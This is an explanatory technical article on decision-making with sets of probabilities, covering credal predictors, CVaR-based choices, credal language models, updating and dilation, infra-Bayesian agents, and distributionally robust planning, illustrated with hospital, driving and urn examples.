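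The method stores the embeddings of all the training images, rescaled so that directions with a lot of ordinary variation count for less. It compares a new image with the 200 nearest of them. Each receives a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks with distance d:

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Adding the weights of the neighbours with label k gives the evidence e(k) for that label, and adding these over all labels gives the total evidence e. The best estimate for label k is p̂(k) = e(k)/e.

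The method then treats the evidence as if it were a count of observations and applies the relative-likelihood cut. The distributions that pass are those with

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another name for the relative entropy in the penalised rule above. The set is therefore a ball around the estimate, and its radius grows as the evidence shrinks. Suppose the estimate for "clear path" is 0.95 and the cut is also 0.95:

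| Total evidence | Range for "clear path" |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 to almost 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 to almost 1 |

An averaged prediction would be 0.95 in every row.

### Choosing with the set

A maxmin decision-maker will still accept a dangerous gamble if the odds are known, so Löhr and colleagues combine maxmin with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst fraction τ of cases. With τ = 0.1, that is the worst tenth.

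The combined rule picks the action a that minimizes

max over q in Q of E_q[(c(Y, a) − v)₊]

Here Q is the credal set, c(Y, a) is the cost of action a when the outcome is Y, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so costs below the threshold v add nothing. The method sets v by trying a grid of values on held-out data and keeping the one that minimizes v plus 1/τ times the average amount by which the cost exceeds v.

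A simulated hospital shows how this works. The costs are:

| | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

Suppose a patient is either healthy or septic, the probability of sepsis lies between 0.01 and 0.4, and v is 5. Sending the patient home has a worst-case score of 0.4 × 15 = 6, treating for flu scores 4.2, and intensive care scores about 3, so intensive care is the choice under the rule. If more evidence narrowed the range to between 0.01 and 0.02, sending the patient home would have the lowest score, 0.3.

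In the simulation, some septic patients had unusual symptoms, and only about 6 of 120 such cases were in the training data. Choosing by expected cost from a single network's predictions gave a CVaR of 10.2 and a mean cost of 1.63. The credal method cut the CVaR to 6.7 and raised the mean cost only to 1.97. Using the same rule with a single network or an ordinary ensemble also lowered the CVaR, but at about three times the mean cost, because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care. With 30 of the unusual cases in the training data, the ensemble did slightly better than the credal method (6.36 against 6.49), so the credal method's benefit came mainly from handling scarce data.

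### Tests on damaged and unfamiliar images

A useful credal set should widen when the input becomes harder to judge. Löhr and colleagues trained a network on microscope images of blood cells and tested it on copies of the images with 11 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. As severity rose, accuracy fell and the credal sets from their method grew substantially, while those from the other credal methods barely grew. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

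Another experiment tested whether the sets were wider for images from other collections than for CIFAR-10 images. The score in the table is the chance that a random image from another collection receives a higher uncertainty value than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain other everyday objects, SVHN contains house numbers, and Places365 contains scenes.

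| Method | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | SVHN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull of 10 networks | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.970 | 0.919 |
| Intervals from 10 networks | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.920 |
| 10 networks trained on their worst losses | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.972 | 0.920 |
| Relative-likelihood ensemble | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.969 | 0.917 |
| Bayesian networks with 10 priors | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.892 | 0.872 |
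| Shifted scores, one network | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.911 | 0.871 |
| Nearby evidence, one network | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.980 | 0.941 |

The new method came first in every column, though it beat the best ensembles by only one or two percentage points. It also took about a tenth of the computation to train. The gap was far larger for the blood-cell network, where the new method scored 0.995 on images of retinas and the other six scored between 0.06 and 0.34. Scores that low mean those methods usually assigned less uncertainty to a retina than to an ordinary blood cell.

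The method also improved decisions, which matters because some researchers doubt that detecting unfamiliar images is the right test of uncertainty. On corrupted images of tissue samples, its CVaR was as good as or better than the other methods' at every severity of corruption. Its average performance was slightly worse on nearly clean images but the best on badly corrupted ones.

### A car that avoids hazards it has barely seen

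In the driving task, a simulated car crosses a small grid to reach a goal. The direct route takes 8 steps and passes through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives along it crash. Its expected reward is 20.4. A safe detour takes 26 steps and always earns a reward of 14.

The car has to plan from a fixed record. Ordinary cells have 1,000 observations each and hazard cells have k, which Löhr and colleagues varied from 1 to 50. They compared three agents, each over 150 random data sets with 1,000 drives per data set:

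- One agent maximised expected reward using the observed crash frequencies. It nearly always drove through the hazards and crashed on about 27% of drives.
- Another used the same frequencies but minimized CVaR with τ = 0.1. It took the detour once the data contained enough crashes. Until then it drove into the hazards, because a cell with no recorded crash had an estimated risk of zero. A cell that causes a crash one time in ten has a 43% chance of showing none in eight observations.
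- The credal agent minimized worst-case CVaR with a cut of 0.15. After eight clean observations, it still allowed for a crash probability of up to 0.21. It never crashed at any value of k.

On a larger map with rarer crashes, the CVaR agent without a credal set still crossed the hazards in 73% of data sets with 90 observations per hazard cell, while the credal agent again never crashed.

This is good evidence against treating "no crash so far" as "no risk", but weaker evidence for preferring sets of probabilities to ordinary probabilities. A Bayesian agent that initially considered every crash probability equally likely would estimate 0.1 after eight observations without a crash, which happens to be correct. With CVaR, it would probably have taken the detour too, but the comparison did not include a Bayesian agent.

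The credal agent also gave up an average reward of 6.4 per drive on the small map because it took the detour every time. This was worth it only if a crash is worse than the reward figures imply. The detour looked safe only because each of its cells had 1,000 observations. Even then, the small upper limits for its 25 intermediate cells added up to a worst-case crash chance of 4.6%. With ten clean observations per cell, it would have been 99%. A robot in a completely unfamiliar town could therefore find every route unacceptable.

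### Language models that return several answers

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) applied the convex-hull method to three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Training several complete copies of each model would have taken a lot of compute, so for each one they trained five adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an unchanged network. The adapters differed in size, learning rate and the sample of training data.

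The five adapters give each possible answer a lower and an upper probability. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers that no other answer beats in this way. If answer A has a range of 0.5 to 0.8 and B has a range of 0.1 to 0.3, the system answers A. If B's upper probability is 0.55 instead, it returns both. This test is stricter than E-admissibility because it compares A's worst case with B's best case even when no single distribution produces both.

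For open-ended questions, the system can't write out every possible answer, so it groups the completed answers by meaning. It then adds the total probability of all the unwritten answers to each group's upper limit, which can increase the system's uncertainty but never reduce it.

The system committed to an answer on 73–91% of multiple-choice questions, and 89–98% of those answers were correct. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the supporting text with the wrong text, the commitment rate on CoQA, a set of open-ended questions about a passage, fell from 31–48% to 4–8%.

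The gain over an ordinary ensemble was small. Averaging the same adapters and thresholding the result let through at most 8% of the corrupted questions. With Google's Gemma model on CoQA, accuracy on the 80% of questions with the most confident answers was 85.0% for the credal method and 84.5% for averaging. The credal rule's main advantage is having no threshold to tune, but the choice of adapters has a similar effect to setting a threshold, because adding more adapters can only widen the intervals.

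Gemma committed on 97% of harmful prompts and 38% of harmless ones because all its adapters agreed on refusing the harmful ones, so a high commitment rate does not mean that a request is safe.

### Learning to be cautious from experience

An earlier system learned how to respond to disagreement instead of following a fixed rule. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, a DeepMind study, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained 20 agents to choose between two urns of coloured marbles. Green marbles gave a reward of 1, red ones −1 and white ones 0. Another agent, the meta-policy, then learned to choose using only the average and spread of the 20 agents' value estimates.

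While training the meta-policy, the researchers added blue marbles that the 20 agents had never seen, which made the agents' estimates diverge. The meta-policy learned to avoid urns on which the agents disagreed if blue marbles lost points, and to prefer those urns if blue marbles earned points. These preferences carried over to yellow marbles, which were new to every part of the system. In a small grid world, agents trained on bad surprises picked up fewer of the unfamiliar grey marbles, but they also missed some green ones because they had more marbles to steer around.

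This lets caution depend on experience, which a fixed maxmin rule does not. But the system learns how to treat one kind of novelty from its experience with another, so a robot whose first surprises were harmless could learn to approach the next one even if it is dangerous.

### When the set leaves out the truth

All of these methods can produce a narrow set of probabilities that is wrong. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, as the results on retinas suggest. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that their adapters share one underlying model, so an error in that model can remain even when all five agree.

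Measuring distance to the training data avoids that problem but depends on the embedding. If the network gives black ice nearly the same embedding as wet asphalt, the robot will find plenty of evidence that the path is clear, and the set of probabilities will be narrow. Observations that aren't independent can also inflate the evidence. A hundred nearly identical video frames of one street can add as much evidence as frames of a hundred different streets. Löhr and colleagues say that the method's sensitivity to the embeddings needs further study.

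The cut is also a choice, and Löhr and colleagues used 0.15 for the car and 0.95 for the hospital and the CIFAR-10 comparison. By a standard statistical result, with one unknown probability and plenty of data, a cut of 0.15 gives roughly a 95% confidence interval and a cut of 0.95 only about a 25% one. The choice matters much more when a robot acts on the limits themselves than when images are ranked from familiar to unfamiliar. It has little effect on the ranking because changing the cut multiplies every ball's radius by the same factor. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* gives an example where the best estimate is 0.6 and a cut of 0.9 produces an interval that misses the true probability. Lowering the cut makes such misses rarer, but as it approaches zero, the set grows to include every distribution and the evidence no longer affects the decision.

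It is hard to check how often a set contains the true distribution, because that distribution is unknown for most images, which have only one label. For CIFAR-10, researchers use the spread of labels from many human annotators as a substitute, but a robot's camera images rarely come with anything similar. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) proposes a weaker test that needs only ordinary labels. It checks whether some weighted average of the networks' probabilities matches the observed frequencies. If the test fails, the set sometimes misses the true distribution. A set can pass and still miss it in particular conditions, such as dusk, because the probabilities only have to match the frequencies on average.

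None of these sets is guaranteed to contain the true distribution at a known rate. Engineers who need such a guarantee have to add a calibration step, such as conformal prediction, and accept its assumptions about future data.

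## Updating a set of probabilities as evidence arrives

A robot that holds a range of probabilities needs a way to revise it. The usual method, called prior-by-prior or full Bayesian updating, applies Bayes' theorem separately to every distribution p in the set C:

p(s | E) = p(s and E) / p(E)

Here E is the evidence and s is a state of the world. The updated set contains all the results.

Suppose a sensor in the earlier corridor example reads "clear" 90% of the time when the corridor is clear and 20% of the time when it is blocked. After one "clear" reading, the lower limit on the probability of a blockage falls from 0.1 to about 0.02 and the upper limit from 0.6 to 0.25. The short route is best whenever the probability of a blockage is below 0.3125, so this one reading is enough to choose it.

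The method fails if the range runs from 0 to 1. Updating by Bayes' theorem never changes a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the values in between still fill the whole range after any reading of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* calls this belief inertia. A range from 0.01 to 0.99 avoids it, since five independent "clear" readings bring the upper limit down to about 0.05. Another remedy is to drop the distributions under which the evidence is very unlikely, similar to the likelihood cut for credal predictors.

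### Plans that do not survive new evidence

Prior-by-prior updating can also make an agent abandon a plan it had considered best. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) shows this with an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow. Suppose the bettor is sure that between 30 and 50 are red. A bet on red pays 1 if the ball drawn is red or yellow, and a bet on black pays 1 if it is black or yellow.

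Before the draw, the bet on red wins with 80 of the 120 balls, so its expected payoff is 0.667. The bet on black could win with as few as 70, so its worst-case expected payoff is 0.583. A maxmin bettor therefore plans to bet on red.

Now someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. With prior-by-prior updating, the probability of red lies between 0.429 and 0.556, and the probability of black between 0.444 and 0.571. Black's lowest probability is higher than red's, so the bettor switches to black, even though the bettor had already planned to do otherwise if this announcement came.

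The switch happens because red and yellow together make up a known number of balls. Once yellow is excluded from the calculation, the bet on red is ambiguous again. A robot that recalculates this way could travel the first half of a route and then turn back, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

Economists call an agent dynamically consistent if it carries out its original plan, and consequentialist if its choices depend only on what can still happen. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) explain that an ambiguity-averse agent must generally give up one or the other. In their experiment with a similar urn, most people who were neutral about ambiguity satisfied both principles, while most who were averse to it violated at least one.

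Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism. Their rules update only some of the distributions, chosen so that the original plan stays best. When yellow pays 1, the bettor keeps the distributions in which black makes up at most half of the remaining balls. When yellow pays nothing, the original plan is to bet on black, so the bettor keeps the distributions in which black makes up at least half. If the bettor can also choose a hedge that pays 19/36 whether the ball is black or red, the two sets no longer overlap. Two bettors with the same evidence about the urn then hold incompatible probabilities because of a prize that neither can now win. This difference is hard to defend if the set is supposed to describe the urn, but the rules do keep each bettor to a sensible plan.

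The alternative is to enlarge the set beforehand so that it combines every allowed chance of yellow with every allowed split of the remaining balls. Economists call such a set rectangular, and robust MDPs usually assume something similar. Here the bettor would have to ignore the only count known for certain, the 40 black balls, and act as if there could be anywhere from about 31 to 51. The worst case for the bet on red then falls to 0.571, so the bettor chooses black from the start and never switches, which makes the plan consistent.

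Bewley's rule avoids the conflict because it compares actions under each distribution separately, and an agent with a single distribution is dynamically consistent. *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium* (Zierhut, 2019) shows that traders who follow this rule and update prior by prior keep to their trading plans.

### Evidence that makes the set wider

New evidence can also turn a precise probability into a vague one, an effect statisticians call dilation. Let A be the event that a fair coin lands heads, and let B be an independent event whose probability q could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose someone who knows both results reveals only whether A and B match, meaning that both happened or neither did. The probability of A then changes from 1/2 to q if they match, or to 1 − q if they don't, and either value could be anything from 0 to 1.

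The chance that both happened is q/2, and the chance that neither did is (1 − q)/2, so the chance of a match is 1/2 whatever q is. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(A | match) = (q/2) / (1/2) = q

P(A | no match) = ((1 − q)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − q

Because q could be anything from 0 to 1, the new probability of A could be too. Whichever answer the agent hears, its probability for A widens from exactly 1/2 to that whole range.

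A robot could face the same problem with a sensor of unknown reliability. Let A be "the corridor is blocked", with a known probability of 1/2, and let B be "the sensor is right". From a reading of "blocked", the robot learns only that A and B are both true or both false. If the sensor could be anywhere from always wrong to always right, the reading widens the probability of a blockage from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

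The philosopher Roger White finds this absurd. He argues that an agent who knows nothing about B should learn nothing about A from hearing that A and B match. He also points out that the agent knows in advance that its probability for A will become the whole range, and asks why it doesn't adopt that range at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the match is irrelevant only when q is exactly 1/2, and is evidence about the coin for any other value. A match and a mismatch also lead to different sets of distributions, even though the range for A is the same. A distribution with q = 0.9 gives A a probability of 0.9 after a match and 0.1 after a mismatch. These average to 1/2, the probability A had before, and the average is also unchanged for every other distribution in the set.

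This reply explains why dilation happens, but dilation can still do harm. Suppose the agent can take a sure payoff of 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if A happened. Without the answer, the bet is worth 0.5 and a maxmin agent takes it. After either answer, the bet's worst case is 0, so the agent takes the 0.4. It would therefore pay up to 0.1 not to hear the answer. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) notes that this conflicts with the standard Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision.

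In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider responding to dilation by changing the update rule or by restricting the sets of distributions an agent may start with. One well-known alternative rule, maximum-likelihood updating, keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability. It doesn't help here, because every distribution gave a match a probability of 1/2. Restricting the set is more promising for a sensor. If tests show that the sensor is right at least half the time, a reading of "blocked" moves the probability of a blockage to between 0.5 and 1. The range is still wider than before, but the reading now counts as evidence of a blockage.

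An agent that commits to a plan also avoids the loss. Taking the bet regardless of the answer has an expected payoff of 0.5 for every q, while taking it only after a match could be worth as little as 0.2. Ignoring the answer is therefore the plan with the best worst case.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

An ordinary Bayesian agent, which assigns one probability to each hypothesis, has neither of these problems. But the standard guarantees for such an agent assume realizability, meaning that one of its hypotheses is true. If all of them are false, more data can make the agent more confident in a bad one.

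In an example from *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025), a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two possible probabilities of heads, 90% and 40%, and starts with equal belief in each. In every round it can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out earns 0.

The agent comes to believe that the coin lands heads 40% of the time. Tails should be rare if the coin lands heads 90% of the time, so every tail counts heavily against that hypothesis. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 40% over 90% are about ten billion to one. The agent therefore bets on tails, expecting to gain 0.2 a round, but it keeps losing an average of 0.2 a round indefinitely, when it could have earned a safe 0 by not betting.

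Lanzani concludes that agents should worry about misspecification, the possibility that all their models are wrong, and should worry more when the models fit badly. The proposed agent still uses Bayes' theorem to weigh its models, but it applies the penalised worst case described earlier to the outcome probabilities within each model. After t rounds, the multiplier on the relative-entropy penalty is

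c · t / LLR

where c is a constant and LLR, the log-likelihood ratio, measures how much better an unrestricted distribution explains the data than the agent's best model does. A poor fit makes LLR large and the penalty small, so the agent becomes more cautious.

For the coin, LLR / t settles at about 0.081. If c is below 0.2, the agent stops betting on tails and places no bets. This avoids the loss, but the agent still misses the 0.2 a round it could earn by betting on heads. A Bayesian who had considered every possible bias would have learned to bet on heads, so the problem comes from leaving out the true bias rather than from Bayes' theorem.

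Lanzani proves that, for some value of c, this rule earns almost the safe payoff when the models are wrong and almost the best payoff when one of them is very nearly right. The proof requires the same model to fit best whichever action the agent takes. That excludes problems in which each action reveals only its own results, and such problems are common in robotics. The right value of c also varies from problem to problem.

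### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Adding more hypotheses works for a coin but not for a street full of people, because an exact model of the street would have to include the people's reasoning, and perhaps their predictions of what the robot will do. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related difficulty for two learners that model each other. A strategy that does well against every opponent in a class may not belong to that class, so at least one learner may face an opponent outside the class it considers.

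Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and it counts as true if the environment always stays within that set. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy suggest fixed probabilities for a household robot's own movements and for objects, and sets of probabilities for people. In Lanzani's example, the hypothesis "heads has a probability between 0.5 and 0.7" would be true without specifying the exact probability.

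The theory also has an update rule designed to keep plans consistent. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain it using pairs of the form

(λμ, b)

Here μ is an ordinary probability distribution over everything that might happen, λ is a scale factor, and b is an offset. Before any evidence, λ is 1 and b is 0. A pair gives a plan with payoff f the value

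λ · E_μ[f] + b

and the agent chooses a plan by maxmin over all the pairs. When evidence L arrives, each pair changes in two ways. The scaled distribution λμ keeps only the part that is compatible with L, and the offset grows by the payoff that the plan would have earned in the branches that L has ruled out, weighted by their probabilities.

In the urn with 120 balls, suppose r balls are red and the announcement is "not yellow". The bettor keeps probabilities of 40/120 for black and r/120 for red, and does not scale them up to add to 1. Yellow would have paid 1, so its probability, (80 − r)/120, goes into the offset. The bet on red is then worth

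r/120 + (80 − r)/120 = 80/120

for every r. The bet on black is worth (120 − r)/120, which could be as low as 70/120. These are the values from before the draw, so the bettor keeps to the plan:

| Worst-case value | Before the draw | After "not yellow", prior by prior | After "not yellow", with the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.667 | 0.429 | 0.667 |
| Bet on black | 0.583 | 0.444 | 0.583 |

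A final step rescales all the values together without changing their order. With only one pair, the offset adds the same amount to every action's value, so the rule gives the same choices as ordinary Bayesian updating.

The offset also removes the harm from dilation. If the agent planned to take the bet on A after either answer, then after a match the bet is worth q/2 plus an offset of (1 − q)/2, for a total of 0.5 for every q. Switching to the sure payoff could be worth as little as 0.2.

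Like Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, this rule is not consequentialist. The information the agent stores after an observation depends on prizes it can no longer win, so that information isn't purely a description of the world. The agent also has to work out what its plan would have earned in every branch that didn't happen, which is easy in an urn problem but much harder for a robot with a camera.

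### What the regret bounds assume and deliver

An agent that updates consistently may still not learn to act well. Researchers usually use bandit problems to study whether it does. In these problems, a learner repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and sees the outcome. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm a fixed credal set that the learner doesn't know. In every round, an opponent picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and the outcome is drawn from that distribution.

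The learner's regret over T rounds is

R = T · V* − expected total reward

where V* is the highest worst-case expected reward of any arm under the true sets. This differs from the regret in the minimax regret rule, which compares an action with the best one for the actual probabilities. If the best guarantee is 0.4 a round, a learner that earns 0.4 has no regret here, even if another arm would have paid 0.7.

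The learner must still know a class of hypotheses that contains a true one, but this realizability assumption is much weaker because a true hypothesis can leave much unspecified. Kosoy's 2024 bound covers classes in which linear equations with unknown coefficients constrain each arm's average outcomes. Regret then grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth. No algorithm can improve on that rate in general.

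The 2025 bounds cover a much wider range of problems, including ones where each "arm" is a whole policy for a task with several steps. For the linear case, Appel and Kosoy reduced the bound's dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis class from Z² to Z. For tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per attempt, regret over T attempts is at most about

H · √(S³ · A · T)

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps would need about 1.6 million attempts before the guaranteed average shortfall fell to 1 unit of reward. The algorithm could well learn faster than that in practice, but Appel and Kosoy do not provide an efficient way to run it.

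Their bounds also mean that the learner doesn't have to stay pessimistic. If several hypotheses are true, it earns on average at least about as much as the most favourable of them guarantees. A robot whose hypothesis class includes "people usually step aside" can learn to benefit when they do.

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak presented an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so the amount of computation grows manageably with the size of the problem. Its regret still grows roughly as the square root of T. The algorithm starts with a small set of outcomes it treats as possible and plays the arm with the best worst case, including a penalty for outcomes outside the set. When the average outcome falls too far outside the set, the algorithm enlarges the set and chooses again. Its early estimates are therefore too optimistic, which encourages exploration, and it needs only about log T enlargements.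 Kosoy and Pathak first proved a weaker bound of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved using their notes.

The efficient algorithm requires both the set of arms and the set of outcomes to be balls. If the outcomes form a simplex instead, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P equals NP. This is a serious restriction because the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes, such as "clear", "person" and "vehicle", naturally form a simplex.

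### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues published the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent in May 2026. The agent stores only the pairs that can determine a worst case, like the corners of a polygon, and the update never creates new pairs. With a single pair, it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four ordinary bandit problems.

In one test, arm 1 gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could reset both probabilities in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, its average reward is 0.3 per round below the better arm's, while always choosing arm 1 could leave an agent 0.5 below.

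This is weak evidence against Bayesian methods. The Bayesian agents in the test were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the allowed values would also have picked arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent had only one hypothesis, so it learned nothing from its results. Even if arm 1 gave higher rewards for a million rounds, the agent would still choose arm 2, because the process might change as soon as it switched. That caution makes sense against an opponent but is wasteful if the arms are merely unfamiliar.

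The "trap bandit" did involve learning. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm paid more, but assigned none to whether the world was risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that always took the arm with the highest expected reward:

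| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

Regret here is the expected loss compared with the best policy for the actual world. The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but a Bayesian with an accurate prior matched it exactly. The prior had to be very wrong to cause trouble. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm had about a 1% chance of catastrophe, for an average loss of 10 units per pull. A Bayesian who knew which arm paid more would avoid the trapped arm unless it put the chance of a risky world below about 4%.

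In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. Its median regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times and losing 0.4 each time. The Bayesian agent's median leaves out rare disasters, but a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs adds only about 15 to its average loss, so it still did better than the infra-Bayesian agent.

Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in one box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which contains $1. The agent followed the best policy, leaving the second box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. It had the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so this tested its planning rather than its learning.

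All of these problems are tiny and stateless, meaning that an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. A delivery robot changes its situation as it acts, and it must plan many steps ahead. Aryal and colleagues leave such problems, along with continuous states and large sets of hypotheses, to future work.

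## Training and planning against the worst plausible model

Engineers have applied the older maxmin rule much more widely than infra-Bayesian methods, both to training models on data and to planning over many steps. They choose a set of plausible models, find the one that would give the worst result, and optimize against it.

### Training on more than the data

A learning program usually adjusts its parameters θ to minimize its average loss on the training examples, where the loss measures how bad each error is. Distributionally robust optimization instead minimizes the loss under the worst distribution near the data:

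min over θ of [ max over Q with d(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ of E_Q[loss(θ, x)] ]

Here P̂ gives each of the N training examples x a probability of 1/N, d is a distance between distributions, and ρ is the radius of the set. A radius of zero gives ordinary training. With a larger radius, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss under more of the conditions the system might meet, but the system does worse if conditions match the data.

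The distance used to compare distributions determines what the imagined opponent can do. A limit on relative entropy lets it reweight the existing examples but not add new ones. A limit on the Wasserstein distance also lets it move them. This distance is the r-th root of the smallest total of m · s^r needed to turn one distribution into the other, where m is each share of probability moved and s is how far it moves. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine* (2024) uses this distance to train a classifier, so the worst case can include examples that differ slightly from all the training data.

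Even the exponent r can change the decision. Suppose every recorded trip used 10 units of charge. Each unit the robot loads takes a minute at the dock, and each unit it runs short adds a 4-minute delay. With r = 2 and a radius of 1, the robot should load 11 units. In the worst distribution, a quarter of trips then use 12 units, and loading and delays together average 12 minutes per trip. If the robot loaded only 10 units, the worst-case average would be 14 minutes.

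With r = 1, the robot should load 10 units whatever the radius, because the opponent can add a million units of usage to one trip in a million, and a spare unit hardly reduces that shortage. If the engineers cap the possible usage, the robot loads either 10 units or the full cap. *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Byeon, 2025) analyses a stocking problem with the same structure and finds that r = 2 leads to better-informed decisions.

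Choosing the radius also involves a trade-off between reliability and the objective. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) reports an experiment where a constraint had to hold at least 90% of the time, with only 20 samples to learn from. Over 20 runs, a radius of 0.3 or more achieved this on average when tested on 100,000 fresh samples. But the best objective value the method could guarantee, where lower is better, rose steeply with the radius. The paper's advice to make the radius as large as possible therefore makes sense only if reliability matters and the objective value does not.

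Some planners adjust the radius to control how cautious the plan is, as in *Cross-Dock Door Design under Uncertainty* (2025) for freight terminals. Others calculate a radius large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, as in *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026). The calculated radius often makes decisions too cautious. With N samples of d-dimensional data, it generally shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d) when d is above 2. Halving it in 10 dimensions takes about 1,000 times as much data, and a camera image has many thousands of dimensions. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that resampling the data or testing several radii on held-out examples adapts better to the problem.

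### Planning many steps ahead

A robot's action also affects which choices it will face next. A robust MDP handles this by combining an ordinary MDP with a set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities. The robot looks for the policy π with the best worst-case total reward:

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of E[Σ γ^t · r(t)] ]

where r(t) is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the simplest kind of robust MDP, the worst case can be different for every state and action, and the best achievable value v(s) of each state s satisfies a worst-case Bellman equation:

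v(s) = max over a of [ min over P(s, a) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′)) ]

For each action, the planner finds the transition probabilities that give the lowest value, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. It starts with a guess for every v(s) and applies the equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9, about 22 passes reduce the error to a tenth of its original size.

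The inner minimum is often easy to find. Suppose "go north" leads to a corner worth 10 with probability 0.95 and leaves the robot stuck, worth 0, with probability 0.05. If the absolute changes in these probabilities can total at most 0.2, the opponent moves 0.1 of probability from the corner to being stuck, and the action's value falls from 9.5 to 8.5. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives fast methods for several kinds of set. These methods often take only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary MDP.

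Suppose the robot now has to cross three icy patches, each with a slip probability between 0.05 and 0.3, and any slip ends the trip. Reaching the far side is worth 1, slipping is worth 0, and there is no discounting. The planner works backwards from the last patch, using the worst-case slip probability of 0.3 for each one. The worst-case value is 0.7 before the last patch, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 before the second, and about 0.34 before the first. If all three patches had a slip probability of 0.05, the robot would cross safely with probability 0.86.

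### Why the opponent chooses separately in each state

The calculation worked because the opponent's choice at one patch put no limits on its choice at the next. This makes the set rectangular, like the enlarged set for the urn of 120 balls. It contains every combination of the choices allowed in each place, just as a rectangle contains every pairing of its x and y values. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, the opponent chooses separately for every state and action. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. Ho and colleagues study sets that limit the total deviation from the estimated probabilities across all the actions in a state. The actions therefore cannot all be as bad as possible at once, so the plan is usually less cautious.

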